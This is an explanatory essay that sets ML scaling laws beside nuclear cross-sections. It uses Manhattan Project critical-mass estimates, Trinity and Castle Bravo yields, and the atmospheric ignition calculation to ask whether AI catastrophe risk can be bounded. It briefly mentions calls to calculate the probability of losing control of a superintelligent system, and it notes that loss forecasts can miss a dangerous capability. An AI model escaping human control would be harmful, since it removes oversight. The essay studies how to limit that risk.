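# Scaling laws and nuclear cross-sections as grounds for predicting risk

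## What scaling laws and cross-sections measure

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a machine-learning model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Nuclear cross-sections measure how readily an atomic nucleus reacts with a particle that comes near it. Researchers use scaling laws to predict the behaviour of larger language models, and cross-sections to predict the behaviour of reactors and bombs, before building them. In the 1940s physicists used cross-sections to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, and a few also argued on paper that such a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.

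Some people now want AI companies to produce a similar argument. The physicist Max Tegmark has asked them to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. It is named after Arthur Compton, who discussed the atmospheric danger with Robert Oppenheimer in the summer of 1942 (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Scaling laws are among the most regular quantitative findings about language models, so they are a natural place to look for such a number. Whether a fitted law of model training could ever support an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe depends on what scaling laws and cross-sections measure, and on the difference between predicting a quantity and setting a limit on it.

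### Cross-sections and the mean free path

A cross-section is the effective target area that a nucleus presents for a given reaction. If neutrons, the uncharged particles that drive nuclear chain reactions, are fired at a thin sheet of metal without aiming, more of them will hit a nucleus when each nucleus presents a larger area, so the area can stand for a probability. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Two physicists at Purdue University chose the name in December 1942 because the area seemed to them as big as a barn by nuclear standards, according to Holloway and Baker's *Note on the Origin of the Term "barn"* (1947).

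A nuclear cross-section need not match the physical size of the nucleus. The US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) gives uranium-235 a cross-section of 583 barns for fission, the splitting of the nucleus, by slow neutrons. For fast neutrons, the best modern value is about 1.2 barns, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021). The geometric area of the nucleus is about 1.7 barns. A cross-section value therefore means little unless the nucleus, reaction and energy are specified.

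Multiplying the cross-section σ of one nucleus by n, the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre of a material, gives the probability of a reaction per centimetre of travel, nσ. Its inverse, 1/(nσ), is the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before the reaction happens. A DOE exercise uses iron, which has a density of 7.86 grams per cubic centimetre and an atomic weight of 55.847, so a cubic centimetre holds about 8.5 × 10²² nuclei. Each nucleus has a cross-section of 2.56 barns for absorbing a slow neutron. Multiplying gives 0.217 per centimetre, so the mean free path is 1/0.217, or about 4.6 centimetres. About 37% of the neutrons will travel further than that before a nucleus absorbs them.

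Different reactions in the same material have different mean free paths. In an alloy of 95% aluminium and 5% silicon, DOE calculates 74.3 centimetres for absorption but only 11.1 centimetres for scattering, in which the neutron bounces off a nucleus and keeps moving. A slow neutron in that alloy will therefore scatter six or seven times, on average, before it is absorbed. This can be calculated from the densities and cross-sections of the two elements, without observing a neutron in the alloy.

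### From single reactions to whole assemblies

Physicists measure nuclear behaviour at two levels. In a differential measurement, they isolate one reaction by firing a beam of neutrons of known energy at a thin sample and using detectors to count what comes out. In an integral measurement, they record how a whole assembly behaves, such as how much uranium it needs to sustain a chain reaction (the critical mass). The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos made both kinds of measurement, as Chadwick describes.

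Differential data can carry uncertainties of up to 30 or 40%, and separate experiments on the same reaction sometimes disagree badly, according to *The methodology for validation of cross sections in quasi monoenergetic neutron field* (2023). Integral quantities are usually much easier to determine precisely, though *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* (2019) questions whether that holds in every case. An integral result tests many numbers at once, so errors in them can cancel. If a calculation uses a fission cross-section that is too high and a number of neutrons per fission that is too low, it can still give the right critical mass. The same numbers may then fail for an assembly with a different shape or composition. *Nuclear Data Needs and Capabilities for Applications* (2015) calls such compensating errors a familiar problem.

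The transport equation connects the two levels. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) calls it "a balance statement that conserves neutrons", and it descends from an equation that Ludwig Boltzmann wrote for gases in 1872. For the neutrons in one small region that move in the same direction with the same energy, the equation sets the rate of change in their number equal to gains minus losses. Neutrons are gained when fission releases new ones, when collisions knock others into that direction and energy, and when an outside source adds some. They are lost when they leave the region or collide with a nucleus. The equation applies to every region, direction and energy simultaneously.

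Cross-sections and densities determine how often each kind of collision happens, and the geometry determines how many neutrons escape. A physicist who has measured a sphere can therefore make predictions about a cylinder by changing the geometry and keeping the cross-sections, because the same equation holds for both. The predictions can still be wrong, since the inputs have errors and solving the equation usually takes approximations.

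### Cross-sections are mostly fitted too

Physicists get most nuclear cross-sections by fitting models to data, as machine-learning researchers do with scaling laws, rather than from theory alone. Experts built the current US library of nuclear data by merging the best available experiments with theory, and Nobre, Capote and colleagues (2025), in *ENDF/B-VIII.1*, describe most of its entries as "hand crafted". *Learning nuclear cross sections across the chart of nuclides* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators vet the measurements, adjust the parameters of a reaction model until its output comes close to them, and check the result against integral experiments. If the check fails, evaluators may go back and change the parameters, so agreement with a well-known critical assembly is partly a product of the fit and is weaker evidence than agreement with an assembly that wasn't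 used in it.

Measurement matters most at resonances, the narrow bands of energy where a neutron matches one of the nucleus's energy levels. Near a resonance peak, the cross-section can differ by several orders of magnitude from its value at a slightly different energy. Nobre, Chimanski and colleagues (2026) write in *Nuclear Reaction Data for Fission Products Off Stability* that the positions of the peaks "cannot be predicted". For stable nuclei, laboratories measure the peaks and evaluators fit a formula to them.

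Many unstable nuclei have no measurements to fit, so models have to extrapolate. For zirconium-98, Nobre, Chimanski and colleagues compared a calculation that treats the nucleus as a sphere with one that allows for its stretched shape, and the two gave substantially different cross-sections. *Extracting Barrier Distributions from Fusion Cross Sections* (2026) warns that nuclear models that fit existing data well won't necessarily do well beyond them. Extending a trend line for AI models raises the same problem.

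### Loss, power laws and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text by assigning a probability to every possible token. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured on held-out text, which was not in the training data. A lower loss means better predictions. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses (in natural logarithms) would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, with an average of 1.39. The model would get the same average loss if it always gave equal probabilities to four tokens, one of which was right.

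A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable numbers), the number of training tokens, or the amount of computation, which grows roughly as the product of the other two. The formula is usually a power law, y = a·x⁻ᵇ, in which multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by the same factor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews the version in common use, which adds a constant floor and uses the power law to describe how the loss approaches it.

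Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −b. This is why researchers plot scaling laws on log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis is a multiplication by ten. Suppose, for example, that the exponent is 0.1 and the loss is 1.00 above its floor at some level of computing power. The excess falls to 0.79 with ten times the computing power, 0.63 with a hundred times, and 0.50 with a thousand times. These points lie on a straight line on log-log axes and on a flattening curve on ordinary axes. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a fifth of the remaining excess, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking even though the log-log line is straight. A straight line over the measured range also does not establish that the line continues beyond it.

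The constants in the formula are specific to a training recipe, which consists of the data, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the architecture of the model, the optimizer that adjusts its parameters, and the settings for all of these. The settings matter a good deal. Lourie and colleagues trained small models under many combinations of settings and fitted a law to the best run at each size. They could see no law with four combinations per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

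*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts scaling laws in the same class as the laws of Kepler, Hooke and Ohm, regularities that people found by measuring. It lists predicting scaling laws from theory among the field's open problems. Nuclear physics is further along, since theory supplies much of the form that evaluators fit, but this is a difference of degree. How widely the fitted numbers apply seems to separate the two kinds of evidence better than whether they were derived or fitted. The fission cross-section of uranium-235 at a given energy is the same in every reactor, while a scaling law that one laboratory fitted to its own recipe may need refitting when the data change.

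Developers and regulators usually care about downstream tasks, which are specific tests of ability such as answering exam questions or writing working code, rather than loss for its own sake. A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs on a task into a number, and the choice of metric can change how capable the model appears. If the right answer to a sum is 4,128 and a model writes 4,127, it scores zero on a metric that requires an exact match but three quarters on one that measures the fraction of correct digits.

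### Forecasts and upper bounds

A forecast is a best estimate of what will happen, with an error range. An upper bound is a number that the true value will not exceed if the stated assumptions hold, and it can be set without a best estimate. For example, "the chance of catastrophe is below this number" states an upper bound.

Suppose a traffic engineer counts the vehicles crossing a road bridge for a year and forecasts that the heaviest load next year, the expected load, will be 90 tonnes, give or take 20. A second engineer decides the rated load, which is the weight the bridge must be able to carry safely. If the deck has room for ten lorries and the law limits each to 40 tonnes, the load cannot exceed 400 tonnes, so a bridge rated for 400 is safe from overloading whatever the traffic turns out to be. The second engineer needs no traffic count and could do this calculation before the road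 exists, so the bound can be sound even when a forecast is impossible.

A bound has drawbacks. The 400-tonne figure is more than four times the likely load, so the bridge will be expensive, and the argument fails if an illegal 60-tonne lorry joins a full deck. Anyone who relies on the bound has to check its assumptions, whereas they could at least test a forecast against past traffic records. A bound can also be true but useless, as in "the chance of catastrophe is at most 100%".

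The atmospheric ignition argument relied on a worst-case bound. The physicists had no measurements of the nitrogen reaction they feared, so they used a value based on the size of the nucleus. Wiescher and Langanke report that later experiments found the true value to be smaller. Research on deep learning has mostly taken the opposite approach. Classical learning theory offered guarantees for simple systems, but neural networks perform better than those guarantees can explain. Simon and colleagues write that the newer work favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". Average-case predictions are a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how a training run will turn out, but they leave open how badly a model might behave.

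An accurate forecast of one quantity may put no limit on any other. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an accurate forecast of it can miss a large change on one kind. Suppose text about some dangerous skill makes up one token in a million, and a larger model goes from predicting those tokens very badly, with a loss of 10, to predicting them perfectly. The overall loss falls by 0.00001. If the overall loss is about 2, a forecast accurate to within 1% has a margin of error of 0.02, two thousand times as large as that change.

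## How cross-sections served estimates of critical mass and yield

Between 1940 and 1945, physicists repeatedly estimated the critical mass of uranium-235, at first with hardly any measurements and later with good ones. Its value is now well established, so comparing it with their estimates shows how well they could predict a system's behavior from separately measured properties. A bomb's yield, the energy it releases, is a harder test because it depends on much more than cross-sections.

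### The Frisch-Peierls error

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum arguing that a bomb made of uranium-235 was possible. Peierls already had a formula for the critical mass, but nobody had directly measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so they had to guess the fission cross-section. Their guess of 10 barns was about eight times too high, and their critical mass came out more than seventy times too small.

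Chadwick reports that the guess seems to have come from a measurement in Paris. That measurement was of natural uranium, which is less than 1% uranium-235, and it included collisions of every kind, not just fissions. The error in the cross-section led to a larger error in the critical mass. With a larger cross-section, neutrons travel less far before they react, so a smaller sphere can sustain the reaction. A sphere's mass is proportional to the cube of its radius, so a sphere with a quarter of the radius contains one sixty-fourth of the material.

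Better evidence than Frisch and Peierls' guess of 10 barns already existed. Merle Tuve in Washington had measured fission in natural uranium in 1939, and his result implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, a third of the modern value. The wartime physicist James Chadwick (not the Chadwick who wrote the 2021 history) saw that the guess was far above Tuve's figure. He also suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, because it was so much smaller than the geometric area of the nucleus. Niels Bohr had argued that fission cross-sections for fast neutrons should not exceed that area, so it gave a rough ceiling, and 10 barns was well above it. The size of the nitrogen nucleus later gave a similar ceiling in the atmospheric ignition calculation.

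The memorandum's main conclusion still held, because a large industrial programme could produce even a critical mass seventy times larger. The memorandum helped persuade the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in 1941 that a uranium bomb was practicable. The committee gave a "most likely" critical mass and a "pessimistic" one, and the true value was slightly larger than the pessimistic figure.

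The table compares the main estimates for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235, using the history that Chadwick assembled.

| Estimate | Date | Percentage of today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls | 1940 | 1% |
| MAUD committee, "most likely" | 1941 | 20% |
| MAUD committee, "pessimistic" | 1941 | 93% |
| Breit and Oppenheimer | February 1942 | 11% |
| Tolman | March 1943 | 65% |
| Oppenheimer | April 1943 | 130% |
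| Bethe | 1943 | 180% |
| Calculation from the constants of spring 1945 | 1945 | 143% |
| Extrapolation from whole-assembly experiments | 1945 | 109% |

The estimates fluctuated instead of converging steadily on the right answer. Chadwick describes the scientists' moods swinging between depression and elation as the amount of material they thought they needed went up and down.

### Better constants and cancelling errors

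When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in spring 1943, its physicists set out to replace the guesses with measurements. They took apart four university accelerators, rebuilt them in New Mexico, and learned to work with samples that often weighed only milligrams. At the start of the project, uncertainties in the fission cross-sections exceeded 25–50%. The physicists had cut them to 5–10% by 1945, and today they are 1–2%. Between 1943 and 1945, the uncertainty in the number of neutrons released per fission also fell, from 15% or more to a few per cent.

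More measurement did not always improve accuracy. A group in Minnesota first put the average energy of fission neutrons about 8% below the modern value. Its results got worse after it obtained a better uranium sample, and by January 1945 its figure was nearly 30% too high. Hugh Richards, who reported the figure, argued that it was correct because it agreed with a separate integral measurement, but Chadwick presumes that errors had cancelled in that comparison. Robert Serber, a theorist at Los Alamos, was still using the Minnesota data in March 1945.

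The first Los Alamos estimate of the critical mass was also more accurate than its inputs justified, because two errors largely offset each other. In April 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, used a fission cross-section about 20% too high and a number of neutrons per fission about 14% too low. His estimate was about 30% above today's value and within 10% of what the much better constants of 1945 would give.

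An arithmetic error also seems to have brought Oppenheimer's estimate closer to today's value. When Chadwick put Oppenheimer's constants through the equation then in use, the result was about 65% above that value. Anyone who compared Oppenheimer's estimate with the 1945 calculation might have thought the method reliable from the beginning. Chadwick puts the real uncertainty in 1943 at 55% below the estimate to 350% above it.

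The 1945 calculation was 43% too high, which is more than the uncertainty of about 20% that came from the constants. Part of the error came from the equation, which treated all neutrons as having the same energy. With today's constants, the equation still gives a result about 20% too high, so even perfect cross-sections would have removed only about half of the error. Errors in the 1945 constants account for roughly another 20%, and the two combine to give about the full error (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

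### Why Los Alamos tested whole assemblies

Serber had written in the *Los Alamos Primer*, his introduction to the project, that critical masses "will have to be determined by actual test" once there was enough material (recounted in Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021, *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*). Enriched uranium began to arrive in quantity only in late 1944. The laboratory did not build a bare critical sphere of it until 1951, so during the war the experimenters had to extrapolate from smaller spheres.

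The experimenters used a method that Enrico Fermi had established in Chicago while building the first reactor. A source supplies neutrons to the material, and detectors count how many come out. As the experimenters add material, each neutron from the source sets off more fissions and the count rises. The count would rise without limit at the critical mass, so its reciprocal falls towards zero as the mass approaches that value. A line through the measured reciprocals, extended to zero, shows roughly what the critical mass is.

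This is an extrapolation from small systems to a larger one, like those that AI researchers make from small training runs. It has one great advantage over theirs, which is that theory says in advance that the reciprocal must reach zero at the critical mass. The experimenters only had to find the mass at which this happened.

Even so, the extrapolations from the smallest spheres disagreed widely, and those from larger spheres came closer to the modern value. The wartime reports never gave a bare critical mass, so Hutchinson and colleagues calculated one from the original data. Their result is 9% above today's value, with an uncertainty of about 5%. They note that the error bars on the wartime data cover only random variation in the counts, and that the systematic errors, which nobody estimated at the time, were probably much larger.

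The whole-assembly (integral) experiments did better than the calculation because they needed fewer assumptions. In a real sphere of uranium, the neutrons scatter, escape and cause fissions at their true rates, whether or not anyone has measured those rates. But the result applies only to that sphere and others much like it. Chadwick concludes that the separate cross-section measurements were still worth making, even though the integral ones were more accurate, because physicists could use the cross-sections to simulate arrangements that nobody had built.

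Measuring a whole assembly still gives a more precise critical mass than calculating it from nuclear data. A modern calculation gives the bare critical mass to within about 4%, while measurements of the critical sphere that Los Alamos built in 1951 give it about ten times more precisely. The two results are not independent, because physicists have in practice calibrated the modern calculation to that sphere.

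### Trinity and the doubts about implosion

Los Alamos produced two kinds of bomb. The first used enriched uranium and a gun mechanism, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full-scale test. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) says that the laboratory had tested every component and that criticality experiments had confirmed the design was reliable. The second used plutonium and implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the material. Most of the scientists would not trust it in combat before a full-scale test, which took place at Trinity in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

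*Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) reports that scientists' predictions of the Trinity test's yield ranged from less than 1 kiloton to 45, and that some wondered whether the bomb would work at all. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) The best-known figures come from a betting pool described in Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. Edward Teller chose about 45 kilotons and Oppenheimer reputedly chose 0.2. Isidor Rabi won with 18, which he picked only because the low numbers were already taken. The pool was a game among scientists not directly involved in the test, so the spread of their bets is not an error range.

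The laboratory's planning figures are better evidence. On 10 July, six days before the test, the laboratory put the most probable yield at 4 kilotons, and it had made safety provisions for up to 20.

The official yield in 1945 was 18.6 kilotons. Los Alamos and the Atomic Energy Commission raised it to 21 in 1963, and a 2021 reassessment gives 24.8 ± 2. The yield predicted as most probable was therefore too low by a factor of roughly five to six, depending on which figure is right. The safety provision covered the 1945 figure but not the two later ones.

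The yield was hard to measure, and physicists were still revising it 76 years later. They find the yield by comparing the products of fission with the plutonium left over, which shows what fraction of the plutonium split. This works only if the debris contains both in representative proportions, and in 1945 the answer varied by about 20% from sample to sample. The most useful fission products also decayed within months, so nobody could measure them again. The 1963 revision relied on data from two bombs the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in 1946.

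Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) found a way round this in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*. Radioactive zirconium from the explosion had decayed into stable molybdenum, which was still in the glass formed from melted desert sand. The extra molybdenum changes the natural mix of isotopes by only a few hundredths of a per cent, but modern instruments can detect the change.

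Other methods give quite different yields. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, measured radioactive caesium and plutonium in four pieces of the glass and calculated 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, which they attribute to the plutonium core alone. They assumed that the glass had captured caesium and plutonium equally well, which they say certainly makes their figure too low. Two studies in the 1990s that also relied on caesium gave 13 and 40 kilotons. Selby and colleagues' figure looks the most reliable, because zirconium condensed from the fireball along with plutonium, whereas caesium did not. Even so, the uncertainty in the measured yield limits how precisely anyone can score a forecast of it.

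Most of the doubt before the Trinity test seems to have been about the implosion. Hanson and Oldham (2021), in *Weapons Radiochemistry*, write that planning for the test began in March 1944 because of "major challenges" in calculating how the implosion bomb would perform. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, spoke of the "enormous step" from the differential and integral experiments to a working device. Two days before Trinity, the laboratory fired a full-scale copy of the bomb without plutonium, and the first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak.

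The uranium bomb depended on the same kinds of nuclear constants, and the laboratory was willing to use it untested. The comparison is imperfect because enriched uranium was scarce, and because being confident that a bomb will explode is different from knowing its yield.

George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who ran the explosives division, trusted his explosives but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' yield calculations, and he bet on about 1 kiloton. The physicists trusted their calculations and worried about his explosives, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. But yield calculations depend on much besides cross-sections, including how the material moves during the explosion. By 1945 the cross-sections were uncertain by 5–10%. Errors of that size could change a calculated yield by more than 10%, but they seem unlikely to explain bets ranging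 from under 1 kiloton to 45.

### Castle Bravo and lithium-7

In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, a US thermonuclear device released 15 megatons, the largest yield of any American test. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, so the actual yield was 2.1 to 2.5 times the prediction. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) gives the ratio as roughly two.

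The usual explanation is a neglected cross-section. Natural lithium consists of two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Both can produce tritium, a fusion fuel, when neutrons strike them, but lithium-7 does so only with fast neutrons. The designers supposedly overlooked the lithium-7 reaction, so the device had more fuel than they had allowed for. The story appears in popular histories of the hydrogen bomb and in internal Los Alamos documents.

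The dates show that the designers were working with a poor value for the cross-section of the lithium-7 reaction. On the day of the test, a physics journal published one of the first papers on the reaction. It gave a cross-section about one-seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate more than sixfold, to within 10% of today's value.

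Bates and Chadwick nevertheless call the explanation false. Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern codes and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. Bates and Chadwick asked colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, to check, and Livermore's own codes gave similar results. They publish the conclusion without the calculation, which is in a separate Los Alamos report, so outsiders cannot easily examine it. But the agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than there was for the old explanation, which rested mainly on a wrong constant and a wrong prediction turning up at the same time.

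The true cause remains unknown. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the error was elsewhere in the pre-test calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how materials respond to extreme pressure and temperature. They add that the reason "may never be fully understood", because few records explain how the scientists resolved the discrepancy. More accurate constants will not fix a prediction if the error is in another part of the model. The wartime equation for critical mass had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Forecasts of a model's loss can fail in a similar way, because forecasters can measure every training run accurately and still extrapolate with the wrong curve.

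Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, write that Castle Bravo's yield of 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". At the request of the scientists running the test, the designers had calculated a maximum possible yield in addition to their forecast of the most probable yield, and they sent the maximum by radio on 18 February. The organisers used the most probable yield to decide how to protect equipment and the maximum to decide how to protect people. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. They worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, and their account is sympathetic to the organisers, but the radio message and Ogle's order both date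 from before the explosion.

The limit on yield did not protect the people of the Marshall Islands. Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours and exposed about 665 residents to excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because a somewhat smaller explosion would still have sent a huge cloud into the stratosphere. A later test of about 7 megatons produced a cloud of similar size.

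By their account, the mistake was in the fallout forecast, which did not properly allow for debris falling from the stratosphere. Months before the test, Navy scientists had also scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada to the yields planned for the Pacific, which were more than a thousand times larger. The planners had little confidence in the result because the winds were more complicated at Bikini and the ground was wet coral instead of dry desert soil. On the scaled-up map, the inhabited atolls were far outside the dangerous area.

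## How the atmospheric ignition calculation bounded an unmeasured reaction

Physicists who worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere had no smaller case to scale up from, whereas the planners of Castle Bravo could scale up a fallout pattern from a smaller explosion. In LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued that such a fire was unlikely to spread, however hot the air became. They assumed a deliberately high cross-section for the reaction they feared and still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it.

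### Fusion in hot air

The feared reaction was fusion, in which two light nuclei merge and release energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely get close enough to merge unless they are moving very fast, as in an extremely hot gas. An atomic bomb heats the air around it. If nitrogen nuclei in that air fused and heated the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

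Nitrogen was the main concern because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen or argon. Wiescher and Langanke explain that two merged nitrogen nuclei should mostly break up into a light fragment and a heavy one. The break-up that releases the most energy produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus).

For the burning to spread, each newly heated region of air has to produce energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates and called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor. If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

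The rate of production depends on four quantities. A nucleus moving at speed v through air with n nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre reacts nσv times a second on average, since nσ is the probability of a reaction per centimetre. Each reaction releases an energy Q but uses up two nuclei, so each nucleus accounts for half of it:

energy production per nucleus = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

The physicists knew that n was about 4 × 10¹⁹. They could calculate v from the temperature and Q from the masses of the nuclei, so the cross-section σ was the only unknown.

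### A ceiling in place of a measurement

Konopinski and his colleagues wrote that the cross-section was "not known from observation", so they used the size of the nuclei instead. The geometric cross-section for two nitrogen nuclei is about 2 barns. Using this value assumes that the nuclei react every time they touch, although some collisions would leave them unchanged.

A nucleus can have a cross-section far larger than its geometric area, as uranium-235 does for slow neutrons. This happens because a slow neutron has a quantum wavelength much larger than a nucleus and, having no charge, is not electrically repelled. Nitrogen nuclei are much heavier than neutrons, and at the energies relevant here their wavelength is shorter than the distance at which they touch. They collide more like billiard balls, so the geometric area is a reasonable limit on their cross-section.

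The choice followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". Konopinski and his colleagues did the calculation with two versions of the cross-section. In the first, it was 2 barns at every energy, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. In the second, it reached 2 barns only at about 8.5 million electronvolts (MeV), enough energy to overcome the repulsion. Below that energy, it decreased according to George Gamow's formula for the chance that one nucleus tunnels through the repulsion of another.

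They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, their figure for the magnesium break-up, although most other break-ups release less. A reaction releases more if the merged nucleus stays whole and emits a gamma ray, but they set this outcome aside because it is rare and because the gamma ray would carry its energy away instead of heating the air. They initially assumed that the fragments of each reaction deposited all their energy where the reaction occurred.

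The argument used measurements to limit the contribution of side reactions. The neutrons, protons and alpha particles produced by fusion could react with more nitrogen and release further energy. But the measured cross-sections for neutrons and alpha particles reacting with nitrogen were only about an eighth of a barn, even at the resonance peaks. This is one-sixteenth of the value assumed for the main reaction, so these side reactions could add little. Steam from a heated ocean might supply extra hydrogen, but the geometric cross-section for hydrogen and nitrogen is only about 1 barn, half the value assumed for the main reaction.

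### The rate of loss and the safety factor

Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. At these temperatures, atoms separate into bare nuclei and free electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons in collisions, and the electrons emit X-rays when the electric field of a nucleus deflects them, a process called bremsstrahlung. Nuclei exchange energy with each other faster than they pass it to electrons, so the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei. Konopinski and his colleagues found the electrons' temperature by setting the energy the electrons receive equal to the energy they radiate, which gave the rate of energy loss.

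The X-rays do not heat the air nearby, because air is transparent to them. Trapping them would not sustain the reaction either, because the energy needed to fill a space with radiation rises as the fourth power of the temperature. By a rough calculation, even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused and none of the energy escaped, the matter and radiation would settle at no more than about 17 million kelvins, whatever the cross-section. That is cooler than Bethe's 1946 figure for the centre of an ordinary star.

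The safety factor is very large at lower temperatures, where few nuclei can overcome their repulsion. At 11 billion kelvins, the production is only a thousandth of the loss, according to Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. That is a safety factor of about 1,000. The factor falls as the temperature rises, and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. (Physicists often state temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion kelvins.)

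At 10 MeV, nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres a second, about 6% of the speed of light. Multiplying this speed by the density and the assumed cross-section gives a reaction rate of 150,000 a second for each nucleus, so a typical nucleus would last about seven millionths of a second. Each reaction releases 17.7 MeV and involves two nuclei, so each nucleus would produce energy at a rate of 1.3 million MeV a second. A safety factor of 1.6 means that it would lose energy 1.6 times as fast, at about 2.1 million MeV a second.

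Konopinski and his colleagues called the small margin "disquieting", but they had two further reasons for confidence. One was that no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because alpha particles would escape from a small region before giving up their energy. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram. They also thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air.

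The other reason was that a large hot region loses energy even faster than a small one. X-rays crossing a large volume of hot air are likely to hit electrons on the way out. In these collisions, called Compton scattering, the X-rays usually gain energy if the electrons are very hot, and carry it away. Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that this loss would become important once the burning had spread a hundred metres or so. They concluded, in a passage Yiu quotes, that it "will make a chain reaction in air impossible" even with bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres (about 19,000 tonnes of uranium).

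### Errors the conclusion can and cannot survive

Energy production is proportional to the cross-section for nitrogen fusion, but energy loss does not depend on it. If the true cross-section is a tenth of the assumed one, the lowest safety factor therefore rises from 1.6 to 16. The table gives the lowest safety factor for other cross-sections, leaving out the extra loss from Compton scattering.

| True cross-section | Compared with the assumed value | Safety factor at the worst temperature |
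|---|---|---|
| 0.2 barns | One-tenth | 16 |
| 1 barn | Half | 3.2 |
| 2 barns | Equal | 1.6 |
| 3.2 barns | 1.6 times | 1.0 |
| 20 barns | Ten times | 0.16 |

The conclusion holds for any cross-section up to about 3.2 barns, so nobody had to know where in that range the true value was. Forecasting how much nitrogen would fuse near a bomb would have required the value itself. The conclusion also holds if each reaction releases less than the assumed 17.7 MeV. If every reaction produced carbon and oxygen, for example, each would release about 10.5 MeV, and the safety factor would be about 2.7.

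An overestimate of the cross-section, like Frisch and Peierls', would have meant that the air was safer than calculated. But if the assumed value had been eight times too low, the safety factor at the worst temperature would have been 0.2, and the argument would have depended on Compton scattering and the difficulty of heating so much air.

Estimates of the energy losses should err on the low side, because overestimating them is dangerous. If the electrons radiated only half as much as Konopinski and his colleagues calculated, the lowest safety factor would be 0.8. They had good grounds for confidence in the calculated loss, since it follows from the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons, which physicists understood much better than nuclear reactions. They knew least about energy production, which they could safely overestimate.

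The conclusion also fails if the calculation left out something important, such as a more energetic reaction or another way for the burning to spread. Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged the distant possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning". They warned that even burning that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The safety factor of 1.6 does not account for the chance that the argument is flawed.

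### What physicists knew before Trinity

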